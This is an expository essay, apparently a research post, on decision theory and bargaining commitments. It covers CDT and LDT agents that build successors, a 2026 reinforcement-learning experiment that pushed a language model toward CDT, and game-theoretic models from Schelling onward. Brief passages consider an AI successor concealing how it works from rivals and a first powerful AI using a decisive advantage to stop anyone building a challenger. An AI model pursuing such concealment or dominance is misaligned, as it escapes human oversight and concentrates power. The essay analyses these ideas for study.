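| Offer whatever the rival insists on | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Never offer more than $5 | $5 | Nothing |
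| Stop at $5 if the rival is open to influence, and otherwise give way | $5 | 1 cent |

The CDT agent treats the kind of rival its successor will meet as fixed, so the third policy is never worse than the others, and the agent builds a successor that follows it. But a rival that foresees this decision gets $9.99 if it is impossible to influence and only $5 otherwise, so it has a good reason to ignore the successor's policy. An LDT agent in the same position would take this into account and might choose the second policy, because a rival that foresaw the choice would gain nothing by demanding $9.99. The CDT agent doesn't count this as a benefit of the second policy, since its choice has no causal effect on what the rival foresaw. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that each agent passes the weakness on to the one it builds, and that CDT agents and their successors "lose all the precommitment wars".

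His argument depends on the successor being able to tell its rivals apart. If it can't, it has to treat them all alike. A successor that offers whatever the rival insists on earns a cent, while a firm one that stops at $5 earns, on average, $5 times the chance that the rival is open to influence. The CDT agent would then build the firm successor unless it thought this chance was below one in 500. An LDT rival that still demanded $9.99 from the firm successor would get nothing.

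### Objections to Yudkowsky's claim

Cohen doubted that Son-of-CDT is definite enough for a rival to single out. He argued that the rival can't mean to exploit every agent created after some CDT agent existed, because some people have already followed CDT, and everyone born since would count. He asked whether an LDT system would also get one cent if its human designer had a CDT ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on.

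Cohen was not persuaded. He said a CDT agent should decide what to build based on which adversaries it expects. If LDT agents would treat some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Otherwise, LDT agents would exploit everyone, and it would be too late for anyone to do anything about it.

This seems a good answer to the idea that rivals exploit an agent because of who built it, but it works less well if they look at how the agent behaves. A rival that can read the successor's code can see that it gives way to demands it can't influence, and doesn't need to know who wrote it. LDT rivals may treat a successor fairly only if it never gives way, and a CDT agent would build such a successor only if it expected doing so to change how those rivals behaved.

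A related objection is that the successor could hide its history. The rival might then mistake it for an agent that had always followed LDT, or might be unsure, in which case demanding $9.99 would risk leaving the rival with nothing. Concealment would help most against a rival that had studied the original CDT agent and wanted to know whether it was now facing that agent's successor, and less against one that could run the successor's code on a few test demands. But an agent that conceals how it works will also find it harder to make its own commitments credible.

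Cohen's other objection is that there may be no rival. If the first very powerful AI system follows CDT and secures a decisive advantage, he argued, it can prevent anyone from ever building a system that could challenge it, and it would gain nothing further from a different decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded part of this before Cohen raised it. He thought that people could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for a limited task, as long as it considered only a limited range of nearby matters, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely modify itself. They disagree about AI systems without those limits, and the answer depends on whether one system would end up without competitors.

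### Does competition favour LDT?

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that selection does not clearly favor LDT agents, as one would expect it to if they could reliably take nearly everything from CDT agents and so end up with most of the resources. Whenever someone describes a way for one-boxers to get rich at the expense of two-boxers, he replies that the two-boxers could have committed to resist, or to take one box in the problems they expected to meet. Such commitments are consistent with CDT because they have good causal effects at the time the agent makes them.

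He applies the same reply to an example from Soares. Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers with equal probability. Under one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and under the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They can't trade with each other afterwards. Soares says LDT agents will agree to accept whichever offer comes. Before they know which one it will be, the agreement has an expected value of $499,999.50 for each of them, so CDT agents would want to bind themselves to it too.

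A supporter of LDT can say that Alice and Bob don't need to prepare, because they can cooperate on the spot. DiGiovanni answers that if Bob adopted LDT beforehand, he did prepare. If Bob adopts it after the offer arrives, his choice helps him only if his reasoning and Alice's are so closely linked that they will make the same decision. DiGiovanni thinks this link needs a separate argument, since two agents can follow the same theory but model a problem differently or rely on different evidence.

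One of DiGiovanni's critics asked whether CDT agents who make all these commitments have in effect become LDT agents, which would vindicate LDT. He replied that they would behave differently whenever a commitment could not influence anyone. Suppose an agent would prefer to make a high demand, and the other side won't see it before making its own. An LDT agent might demand a fair share because it thinks similar agents will reason the same way. If they don't, it has given up a better deal for nothing. DiGiovanni argues that selection favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, and that this gives an agent no reason to act as if others had observed it when they haven't.

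He and Yudkowsky mostly discuss different cases. A CDT agent can protect itself by committing if the rival forms its policy after seeing the commitment. But CDT gives the agent no way to influence the demand if the rival modelled the agent beforehand or will disregard the commitment.

How much this matters depends on how often others predict an agent in ways it can't influence. Soares thinks this happens constantly, because people reveal how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate's manner affects both how boldly she behaves in an interview and how much the interviewer likes her. DiGiovanni replies that the candidate can decide beforehand to be bold, which causes her to appear confident. People are rarely modeled in enough detail for anyone to know which decision theory they would commit to. An AI system is in a weaker position if someone kept a copy of it from before it made its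 commitments.

### Do agents correct their own decision theories?

The CDT buyer in the adversarial offer learns nothing new from losing money, because he expected the box to be empty. He can conclude that he should bind himself before the next prediction, but his own theory gives him no reason to think that buying was a mistake. An EDT agent reviewing the same sale would call it a mistake. As DiGiovanni notes, there is no neutral measure by which taking one box is better, because the rival theories disagree about what to measure.

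The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, says in its 2026 research agenda that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, citing Cooper and co-authors. It asks whether how future AI systems bargain might therefore depend on attitudes they inherit from earlier systems or from people. In this respect, decision theories would resemble values more than beliefs about facts. People who expect agents to agree more about decision theory compare decision theories to priors, the beliefs an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Evidence leads agents to similar beliefs from many different priors, though not from all, and reflection might do the same for agents with different decision theories.

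An agent may also be able to change its behaviour without changing its theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea, which Neal also uses, that even CDT may favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent might be the predictor's simulation. The paper studies how far this approach extends to other problems. The approach might help the proposer who faces the $9.99 demand. If the responder chose her policy by simulating him, he could refuse to offer more than $5 in the hope that he was the simulation and that she would then demand less. But he would have to care what the real proposer earned, and the approach would not help him against a responder who predicted him in some other way.

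### What reinforcement learning produces

An AI system may never choose its decision theory, because training can determine how it behaves. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. DiGiovanni cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) about reinforcement learning methods that learn the value of each action. Under certain assumptions, these methods can converge only on ratifiable policies, which are policies that still look best once chosen. In Newcomb's problem, they can therefore converge only on taking both boxes.

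He also quotes an argument by Scott Garrabrant about an EDT agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The agent starts out cooperating, but sometimes defects at random in order to learn. The opponent can't predict these random defections, so it cooperates, and the agent learns that it does better when it defects. It then defects more often, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. The agent treats the opponent's change as unrelated to its own, so it never learns that its defection caused the loss of cooperation, and it ends up behaving like a CDT agent.

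*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers told the model that it was playing against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone defector got 2 points, and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each one by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

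Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely, as it does with any mixture of the two. Each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. But every answer in a unanimous group scores exactly the group average, so training never rewards cooperation for this higher score.

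After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT was the correct decision theory. On 24 of 130 decision theory questions from an existing benchmark, its answer changed from one that agreed only with EDT to one that agreed only with CDT, and on two it changed in the opposite direction. When asked whether cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, it answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. The training therefore changed its moves in the game and also led it to defend CDT in abstract discussion.

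The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In more varied settings with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it with later training. But the total amount of training in these settings could be much more than 70 steps. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

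## What makes a commitment work in bargaining

An agent that adapts to every demand can end up with a cent. It can stop adapting, without changing its decision theory, by arranging to lose more if it gives way than if it refuses. The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He thought bargainers can win a larger share by limiting their own options, and that strength, wealth and skill in debate are sometimes no help.

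### Schelling's argument

When two sides both prefer agreement to no agreement, there is usually a range of deals that both would accept. Wherever they settle in that range, at least one side would have taken less, and the other side knows it. So each side concedes only when it expects that the other won't.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather not buy it. Once the seller has seen the bet, she must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

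Schelling thought real bargainers do similar things. Union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members so much that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. A government's negotiators can hold firm if the law limits what they may concede and the legislature won't meet in time to change it. A buyer can send an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000.

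In the demand game, suppose one player binds himself to $9 before the other names her demand. She can then get $1 or nothing, so her best response is to ask for $1. Schelling compares this to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about who could still have prevented an accident. The player who has bound himself can no longer prevent an impasse, so she has to.

For a commitment to work, one bargainer must commit before the other does, and the other must see the commitment and believe it. Undoing it must also leave the first bargainer worse off, and the second must be someone who responds by taking what is left.

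### Committing before the other side

If she has already bound herself to $5, he can get $5 by asking for it, and he gets nothing by binding himself to $9. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, so whoever says them first wins. But if people bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, causing an impasse. The success of his commitment depends on her learning of it before she makes her own. Schelling adds that a bargainer may gain if his opponent knows he can't be reached, because news of her commitment can't deter him from making his own.

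The order of commitments can also affect the total payoff. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an adviser and a client who can bind themselves to payments, such as refunds and tips, before the adviser learns the facts. If the adviser commits first, their combined payoff is at least what they would get from the best single action chosen without advice. If they commit simultaneously, they can end up with less in total than in any equilibrium of the game without payments.

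### Being seen

If one bargainer has secretly committed to demanding $9 and the other asks for $5, neither gets anything. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose that he has to pay a $1 fee to bind himself to $9, and that if he doesn't, he will settle for whatever she leaves him. She checks whether he is bound and then asks for either $1 or $5. These are their payoffs, his first:

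| | She asks for $1 | She asks for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| He binds himself | $8, $1 | −$1, $0 |
| He doesn't | $9, $1 | $5, $5 |

If her check is always right, he binds himself and makes $8 instead of $5. Now suppose it is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that he will pay the fee, she will dismiss any sign that he hasn't as an error and ask for $1 anyway. But then he would do better to save the fee and take $9, so she can't be right to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither of them randomises, he doesn't bind himself and she asks for $5 whatever her check shows, so he gains nothing from being able to move first.

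In reply, van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. In the example above, he binds himself 99.7% of the time. She asks for $1 whenever he looks bound, and about 74% of the time when he looks unbound, because she suspects an error. The risk that she will ask for $5 is just enough to make the fee worth paying. He makes $7.98 on average, two cents less than if her check were perfect.

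Later work mostly supports this reply. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives a little noise, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover pay for a more accurate look at what the first has done, and finds an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the full value of commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four levels of signal quality in the laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Slight noise therefore seems to be a smaller problem than Bagwell's result suggests. But the equilibrium in which the second mover ignores her check still exists, so the first mover also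 depends on her expecting him to commit.

### Being believed

In the same example, asking for $5 gets her $5 if he is free and nothing if he is bound, so she should settle for $1 only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that he is bound. If he could just as easily claim to be bound when he is free, the claim won't persuade her. Schelling advises making the claim true, because it is usually easier to prove something true than something false.

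However, a bargainer whose commitment is real may still be unable to prove it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in lending. A borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower later defaults, a court gives one of her assets to the investor. A more valuable asset makes default less tempting, so she has more power to commit to repaying.

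In Li's example, each unit the borrower raises is worth two units to her before repayment. If the investor knows that her asset is worth 0.75, she offers 50% interest, raises 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. If he knows that it is worth only 0.24, she can credibly promise at most 20% interest, so she raises 0.2 and makes 0.16. If only she knows which of the two values is right, she makes 0.16 in both cases.

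This is because a borrower with the smaller asset would like to copy the 50% offer and then default. If the investor believed her, she would make 2 × 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.76. The investor allows for this and lends less. A borrower who intends to repay could then save on interest by offering a slightly lower rate. A borrower who intends to default wouldn't gain from the lower rate and would lose by raising less. An investor who understands this will trust the lower offer and lend almost as much as before. Borrowers who intend to repay therefore abandon any offer on which others would default, leaving only terms that the weakest borrower would honour.

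Li uses the Intuitive Criterion, a standard assumption that here means the investor never attributes a surprising offer to someone who could only lose by making it. The model is also about contracts, not about dividing a fixed sum. If the result carries over to bargaining, a player who is bound to $9 gains nothing from being bound unless he can prove it to the other player, for example by showing her the contract.

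### Being costly to undo

Schelling points out a weakness in the bet on the house. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, she can sell for $16,000 and he will win nothing, so he has reason to accept. Buyer and seller must then bargain without the commitment. The buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller can't negotiate with them all. Schelling also imagines firms that take the other side of such contracts and would lose their reputation if they renegotiated.

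A bargainer who has staked his reputation on a commitment can sometimes get out of it by reinterpreting what he promised, and the other side may help him. If management can show that a union's demand for pay based on "productivity" has several meanings, the union can accept less without seeming to retreat. Schelling thinks a round number or a principle makes a firmer commitment than a figure like $2.07½, because nobody would believe that a union could not accept a fraction of a cent less.

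### Facing someone who responds

The seller may be so angry about the bet that she keeps the house out of spite. Or she may be unable to go as low as the buyer assumed. If she can't accept less than $17,000, he has made a sale impossible by binding himself to pay no more than $16,000.

People can protect themselves by making it clear in advance that they won't respond to threats. In Schelling's example, police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that they can't erase, and an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver. The driver then has no reason to threaten the officer, who can't cancel the ticket. Ignorance and stubbornness can also protect someone, but only if the other side knows about them before committing to the threat. If the other side learns of them later, they lead to the outcome both sides wanted to avoid.

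### When backing down is possible but costly

The size of a demand can also affect whether the other side responds. In Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), two players name their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses whether to stick to his own or accept what the other has left. A player who accepts also incurs a penalty that grows with the amount he concedes, as when a politician loses votes by retreating from a public demand. In the simplest version, he pays k dollars for every dollar by which the two demands together exceed the total.

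Suppose k is 1 for both players, they are dividing $10, and he demands $9. If she asks for $2.50, the demands exceed the total by $1.50. If she backed down, she would get $1 and pay $1.50, so she prefers an impasse. If he backed down, he would get $7.50 and pay $1.50, leaving him $6, so he does. She can easily hold out because his demand leaves her so little, while he has a lot to lose because her demand is modest.

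A demand of $9 therefore can't be part of an equilibrium here. Dutta shows that the players demand exactly $10 between them, and that her share divided by his lies in this range:

k₂ / (1 + k₁) ≤ her share / his share ≤ (1 + k₂) / k₁

where k₁ is his cost and k₂ is hers. If both costs are 1, each player gets between $3.33 and $6.67. If both are 10, the range narrows to between $4.76 and $5.24. If his cost is 20 and hers is 10, he gets between $6.45 and $6.77. As Schelling argued, the player who finds it harder to retreat gets more.

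Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the players make new demands after an impasse, so patience matters too. Write δ for the value today of a dollar in the next round. If the players always avoid plans that both would want to replace, they agree immediately, and as the costs of backing down become very large, their shares approach a single division:

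his share / her share = (k₁ / k₂) × (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If both players have equal costs, one who values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents gets twice as much as one who values it at 90 cents. In this model, a player incurs a cost for accepting the other's offer but not for lowering his own demand in the next round. Dutta argues that the news covers an open concession more heavily than a change of position between rounds. This may be true of some negotiations, but a union's members would probably notice both.

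### Commitments that usually fail

In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, promised that his government would not back down on pensions and labour law in talks with its creditors. In July he accepted pension cuts and labour market reforms in exchange for an €86 billion rescue package. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators draw such "red lines" when most observers expect them to give way.

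In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to bind themselves to it. Each attempt has a small probability of success, and the other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If the prices are incompatible, a player whose attempt failed can insist or compromise. They settle between the two prices if both compromise, and there is no deal if both insist.

When an attempt to commit is unlikely enough to succeed, both players always try, and their demands add up to slightly more than the total. Suppose two players are dividing $10, care only about the money, split the difference when both compromise, and each have a 5% chance of being bound by their attempt. Each then demands $5.25. Usually neither is bound, and each gets $5. If only one is bound, that player gets $5.25 and the other gets $4.75. One time in 400, both are bound and get nothing.

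Even very weak commitments can greatly affect the division, because the outcome depends on how the two players' chances of committing successfully compare. If his attempts succeed 2% of the time and hers 1%, he gets about two thirds of the $10. Halving both chances would hardly change this. Tatur also lets players break a successful commitment by taking a penalty, and finds that the division depends on how often they face any penalty, as long as it is sometimes high enough to rule out a compromise. This may explain why negotiators use commitments they could break without much damage.

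More surprisingly, a player who is better at haggling over the final compromise ends up with less. The other side expects little from a compromise with him and is therefore more inclined to insist, so he has to start with a more modest demand.

### Two different divisions

Dutta's players reach the Kalai bargaining solution as the costs of backing down become very large. This solution gives both sides the largest gains possible while keeping the gains in a fixed ratio. Tatur's players reach the generalised Nash solution as the chance of being bound approaches zero. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to a power that represents that side's bargaining strength.

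If both players value money equally and are otherwise alike, the Nash and Kalai solutions both split $10 evenly. Dutta gives an example from Kalai where they differ. A man and a woman divide 100 chips, each worth $3 to him and $1 to her. With equal bargaining strength, the Nash solution gives them 50 chips each, so he gets $150 and she gets $50. The Kalai solution with equal gains gives him 25 chips and her 75, so each gets $75.

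The difference comes from what a player loses by holding out or conceding. In Dutta's model, the penalty for conceding a chip doesn't depend on the chip's value to the player. If his chips triple in value, he has more to lose from an impasse but the penalty stays the same, so he is more willing to concede. In Tatur's model, he weighs the gain from a slightly better deal against the expected loss from risking no deal. Tripling the value of his chips triples both, so he is no more willing to concede than before.

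Dutta's assumptions seem to fit an elected leader who will be badly hurt by any visible retreat, while Tatur's seem to fit a negotiator whose announcements rarely end up binding him. In both models, a player gets more when it is harder for him to back down, but he can get nearly everything only if the other side has almost no power to commit or, in Dutta's model, is far less patient.

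## When both sides try to commit

The buyer in Schelling's house sale gains from his bet because the seller has not made one of her own. In many negotiations both sides could make such a commitment, and neither can be sure of making it first. Economists have since asked whether rational bargainers would knowingly risk the impasse that follows if both commit. Their answers depend on assumptions such as what commitments cost, how often they fail and who can see them.

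### Backing down at a private cost

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modeled part of Schelling's argument as a two-stage game, which Dutta later adapted. Both players first make demands, and if the demands clash, they choose simultaneously whether to hold firm or accept what the other's demand leaves them. Crawford's players each learn their own penalty for backing down only after the demands clash, without learning the other's, and they sometimes fail to agree. In Dutta's version, both players know both penalties from the start, and they always agree.

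Suppose two players are dividing $10 and may demand only $5 or $6. If their demands total more than $10, each player has a 5% chance of finding that backing down would ruin him, and otherwise he can back down without penalty. If both back down, each gives up half the excess, so two players who demanded $6 get $5 each.

When both players have demanded $6, one may find that he is free to back down. If the other player holds with probability s, the free player can expect 6(1 − s) dollars from holding and 4s + 5(1 − s) from backing down, so holding is better whenever s is below 20%. Free players therefore can't all back down in equilibrium, because each would then face an opponent who holds only 5% of the time, and would do better to hold. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, a free player holds about 16% of the time. This brings each player's overall chance of holding to 20%, so they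 reach an impasse 4% of the time. Both players are bound in only one case in 400. In all the other impasses, at least one of them could have backed down without penalty but gambled that the other would.

It might seem that they should avoid all this by demanding $5 each. These are their average payoffs, his first, when free players sometimes hold and sometimes back down after any clash:

| | She demands $5 | She demands $6 |
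|---|---|---|
| He demands $5 | $5.00, $5.00 | $4.44, $5.45 |
| He demands $6 | $5.45, $4.44 | $4.80, $4.80 |

Each player does better to demand $6, whatever the other demands. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they end up with less than they could have had, $4.80 each instead of $5. There are also lopsided equilibria after a clash, in which one player always holds and the other backs down if free to, but these still end in an impasse whenever the second player is bound.

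Oddly, the players can keep their demands moderate only if they are quite likely to be bound by them. With these numbers, a player facing a demand of $5 gains by demanding $6 instead of $5 unless the chance of being bound is above about 30%. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that Crawford found the same pattern in general, with some possibility of disagreement in every equilibrium when high costs of backing down are improbable.

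### A small cost of committing

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), each player either pays a small cost to commit to a demand or waits. A player who waits can still accept whatever the other leaves. Suppose again that there is $10 to divide, that committing costs 10 cents, and that two uncommitted players split the money evenly. Suppose also, for now, that attempts to commit never fail.

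Nobody would pay to demand $5 or less, because a player can get at least as much by waiting, without the fee. He gets $5 if the other player also waits, and whatever she left if she has committed. Each player can therefore expect any commitment by the other to be for more than $5. Two such commitments always clash, so the size of his demand matters only if she has waited. In that case he should ask for the whole $10, or a cent less to give her a reason to agree. Each player is left with two sensible options, waiting and demanding everything.

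In two of the three possible outcomes, one player demands everything while the other waits. In the third, neither knows what the other will do, and each demands everything just often enough to make the other indifferent between waiting and demanding everything. If p is the probability that a player demands everything, the other makes an average of 5(1 − p) dollars by waiting and 10(1 − p) − 0.10 dollars by demanding everything. These are equal when p is 98%. The players then reach an impasse 96% of the time and make an average of 10 cents each. Lowering the fee to one cent leaves both players worse off, because each then commits 99.8% of the time and makes an average of one cent.

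The fee removes the compromise in which both players commit to $5. Without the fee, those commitments are best responses to each other, but the fee makes each player prefer to wait, save 10 cents and take the $5 that the other has left. Once one of them waits, the other would rather demand everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen show that similar results hold without a fee if players avoid any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

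In an earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen argue that when both sides try to commit, the only workable alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has nearly all the authority. Side payments between the parties don't make a compromise workable.

### Why a small chance of failure makes both sides try

Now suppose that each player's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, independently of the other's, and that a player whose attempt fails is not bound by it. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that, if the fee is small enough, the only outcome that remains is for both players to try to claim everything. They reach an impasse whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q², or 81% of the time if q is 90%.

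These are his average payoffs in the example above, with the 10-cent fee:

| | She waits | She tries for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts always succeed, he waits | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| Attempts always succeed, he tries for $10 | $9.90 | −$0.10 |
| Attempts succeed 90% of the time, he waits | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Attempts succeed 90% of the time, he tries for $10 | $9.40 | $0.85 |

If attempts to commit always succeed, the game is a form of Chicken, in which each player should try to commit only if the other waits. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) trace the unavoidable clash to commitments that can fail and that players can attempt only before the negotiation starts.

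Suppose he is certain she will try for $10. Nine times in ten she succeeds, and he gets nothing whether he tried or not. One time in ten her attempt fails and she is free. If he waited, they then split the money and he gets $5. If he tried, he gets $10 when his attempt succeeds and $5 when it fails, an average of $9.50. Since she is free only one time in ten, trying is worth 95 cents before the fee and waiting is worth 50 cents. His choice matters only when she is free, so he should plan for that case, in which he wants to be bound. When attempts always succeeded, that case never arose, and an attempt against hers just wasted the fee.

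In general, trying gains him 5q(1 − q) dollars, minus the fee, against a player who also tries. She reasons the same way, so with a 10-cent fee, both players will try as long as q is between about 2% and 98%. Neither can deter the other by being known to try.

More reliable commitment therefore hurts both sides over most of this range. When attempts succeed half the time, the players reach an impasse 25% of the time and make $3.65 each. At a 90% success rate, they make 85 cents each. One player can again wait and let the other have everything only when attempts almost never fail.

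Miettinen and Vanberg observe in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023) that this small cost can make impasse much more likely than in Crawford's model. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), Miettinen regards the unavoidable waste as the key finding of the recent literature and a challenge to received wisdom. The players fail to agree because each has a good reason to try to commit himself, even though neither is hiding what a deal is worth to him.

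### Commitments that wear off

Negotiations usually continue after an impasse. In 2014 Ellingsen and Miettinen published a model in which players can bargain indefinitely and their commitments lapse at random. A player whose commitment has lapsed can concede or commit again. Both players begin by committing to incompatible demands, and they agree as soon as one commitment lapses. Conflict therefore only delays agreement, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

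A simple version shows why. Suppose that each commitment lapses at a constant rate m per month and that both players discount the future at a rate d per month. If her commitment lapses first, his demand has to leave her at least as much as she could expect by binding herself again. Doing so would put them back where they started, each equally likely to be the next to give way. Each player's prospects there are half of the total, reduced for the expected wait until one of the two commitments lapses:

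share of the player who gives way = m / (d + 2m)

Let d be 0.1 and the total $10. If commitments last 100 months on average, the player who gives way gets $0.83. If they last ten months she gets $3.33, and if they last one month she gets $4.76. She gets more when her opponent's commitment is shorter because she can more easily refuse a poor offer. Ellingsen and Miettinen also find that a player can expect a larger share if he is more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk.

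### When one side also makes the final offer

In these models, players lost something by waiting because two uncommitted players split the money evenly. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies a case where one side loses nothing by waiting. A proposer and a responder divide €12, and if they fail to agree, the proposer gets €2 and the responder gets nothing. Before the proposer makes her offer, one or both players can bind themselves to a minimum share. Commitments are free, visible and irreversible.

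If neither side can commit, the proposer can take all €12. If only the responder can, he commits to demanding €10, and the proposer can do no better than accept the remaining €2.

When both can commit simultaneously, any two demands that add up to exactly €12 and give the proposer at least €2 are best responses to each other, as in the ordinary demand game. But committing can never get the proposer more than staying free would, and it may get her less. If she stays free, she can see what the responder has committed to, offer him exactly that, and keep the rest. Suppose instead that she commits to €6 because she expects him to ask for €6, and he turns out to have committed to €7. She then gets €2, when staying free would have got her €5.

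A responder who works this out will again demand €10, so the proposer, who makes the final offer, ends up with the least she would accept. This prediction holds only if she has some doubt, however small, about what he will demand. If she is certain, she loses nothing by committing to exactly the remainder, and every division that gives her at least €2 is possible again. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, participants in both roles mostly committed to equal splits.

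### Convincing the other side first

So far each player has needed something external, such as a contract or an angry electorate, to bind him. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows that it can be enough for the other side to suspect that he is stubborn. In the model, each player has a small probability of being a type who always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer of at least that much and rejects anything less. All other players are rational but can imitate this type.

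Each side announces a demand. If the demands are incompatible, both sides hold out until one gives way. A rational player could propose a compromise, but this would show that she isn't stubborn, while her opponent still might be. He could keep insisting on his demand, and she would have no reason to wait. Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers frequently, revealing that you are rational amounts to accepting the other side's demand. Each player therefore only has to decide when to give way, if ever. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

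In equilibrium, a rational player is indifferent between giving way now and holding out a little longer. Holding out delays what he would get by giving way, and he puts up with the delay because she may give way first. This determines how fast she has to give way, writing each demand as a fraction of the total:

her concession rate = his discount rate × (1 − her demand) / (her demand + his demand − 1)

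Suppose each demands 0.6, or $6 of the $10, and has a discount rate of 1 per year, so a dollar a year from now is worth about 37 cents today. If he gives way, he gets $4, and waiting costs him $4 a year in lost value. If she gives way, he gets $6, a gain of $2. She must therefore give way at a rate of 2 per year to keep him indifferent between waiting and giving way, and he must do the same for her.

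Only rational players ever give way, so the longer she holds out, the more likely it becomes that she is stubborn. If she began with a probability z of being stubborn and didn't give way at the very start, he becomes certain of it after

time to full conviction = −ln(z) / her concession rate

If z is 0.1 for her and 0.01 for him, she would need ln(10)/2, or 1.15 years, to convince him fully, and he would need ln(100)/2, or 2.30 years, to convince her.

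But these times can't differ in equilibrium. If he became certain after 1.15 years that she was stubborn, while she still thought he might be rational, he would give way then if he were rational. She would foresee this and refuse to give way just before it, so he would have no reason to wait through those last weeks. The two must therefore become convinced of each other's stubbornness at the same time. The player who would take longer to convince the other can catch up only by sometimes giving way at the start, because holding out after that is stronger evidence that he is stubborn.

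In this example he gives way at once with probability 0.9. Suppose there are 100 men in his position and one is stubborn. Ninety accept her demand immediately. One of the remaining ten is stubborn, so the chance that a man who holds out is stubborn has risen to 0.1, the same as the chance that she is. They are evenly matched from then on, and if neither has given way after 1.15 years, each is certain that the other is stubborn.

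A rational woman in her position gets an average of 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $4 = $5.80, and a rational man in his gets $4. Both are probably bluffing and neither moved first, but she does better because her bluff would become convincing sooner. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of notes on Abreu and Gul's model, suggests measuring a player's weakness by how long their bluff would take to become fully convincing.

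If they had been equally likely to be stubborn, neither would have given way at once. A rational player would then expect only $4, the same as by giving way at the start, so at least $2 of the $10 would be wasted. Nearly all of this waste would come from delay. If each has a 0.1 chance of being stubborn, they hold out forever only one time in 100.

### Asking for less in order to win

A player convinces the other sooner if he is more likely to be stubborn, if the other is more impatient, or if he asks for less. Suppose both players have a 0.01 chance of being stubborn and she demands $6. If he also demands $6, he expects only $4. If he demands $5 instead, the formula gives a concession rate of 4 for her and 5 for him, so she is now the slower one. She gives way at once with probability 1 − 0.01^0.2, or about 60%, so he expects $4.60.

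This is because his smaller demand leaves her more to gain by giving way, so she loses more with each month of waiting. She will keep holding out only if she expects him to concede faster. The faster she expects him to concede, the sooner he looks stubborn if he hasn't. Similarly, in Dutta's model, a modest demand is easier to hold.

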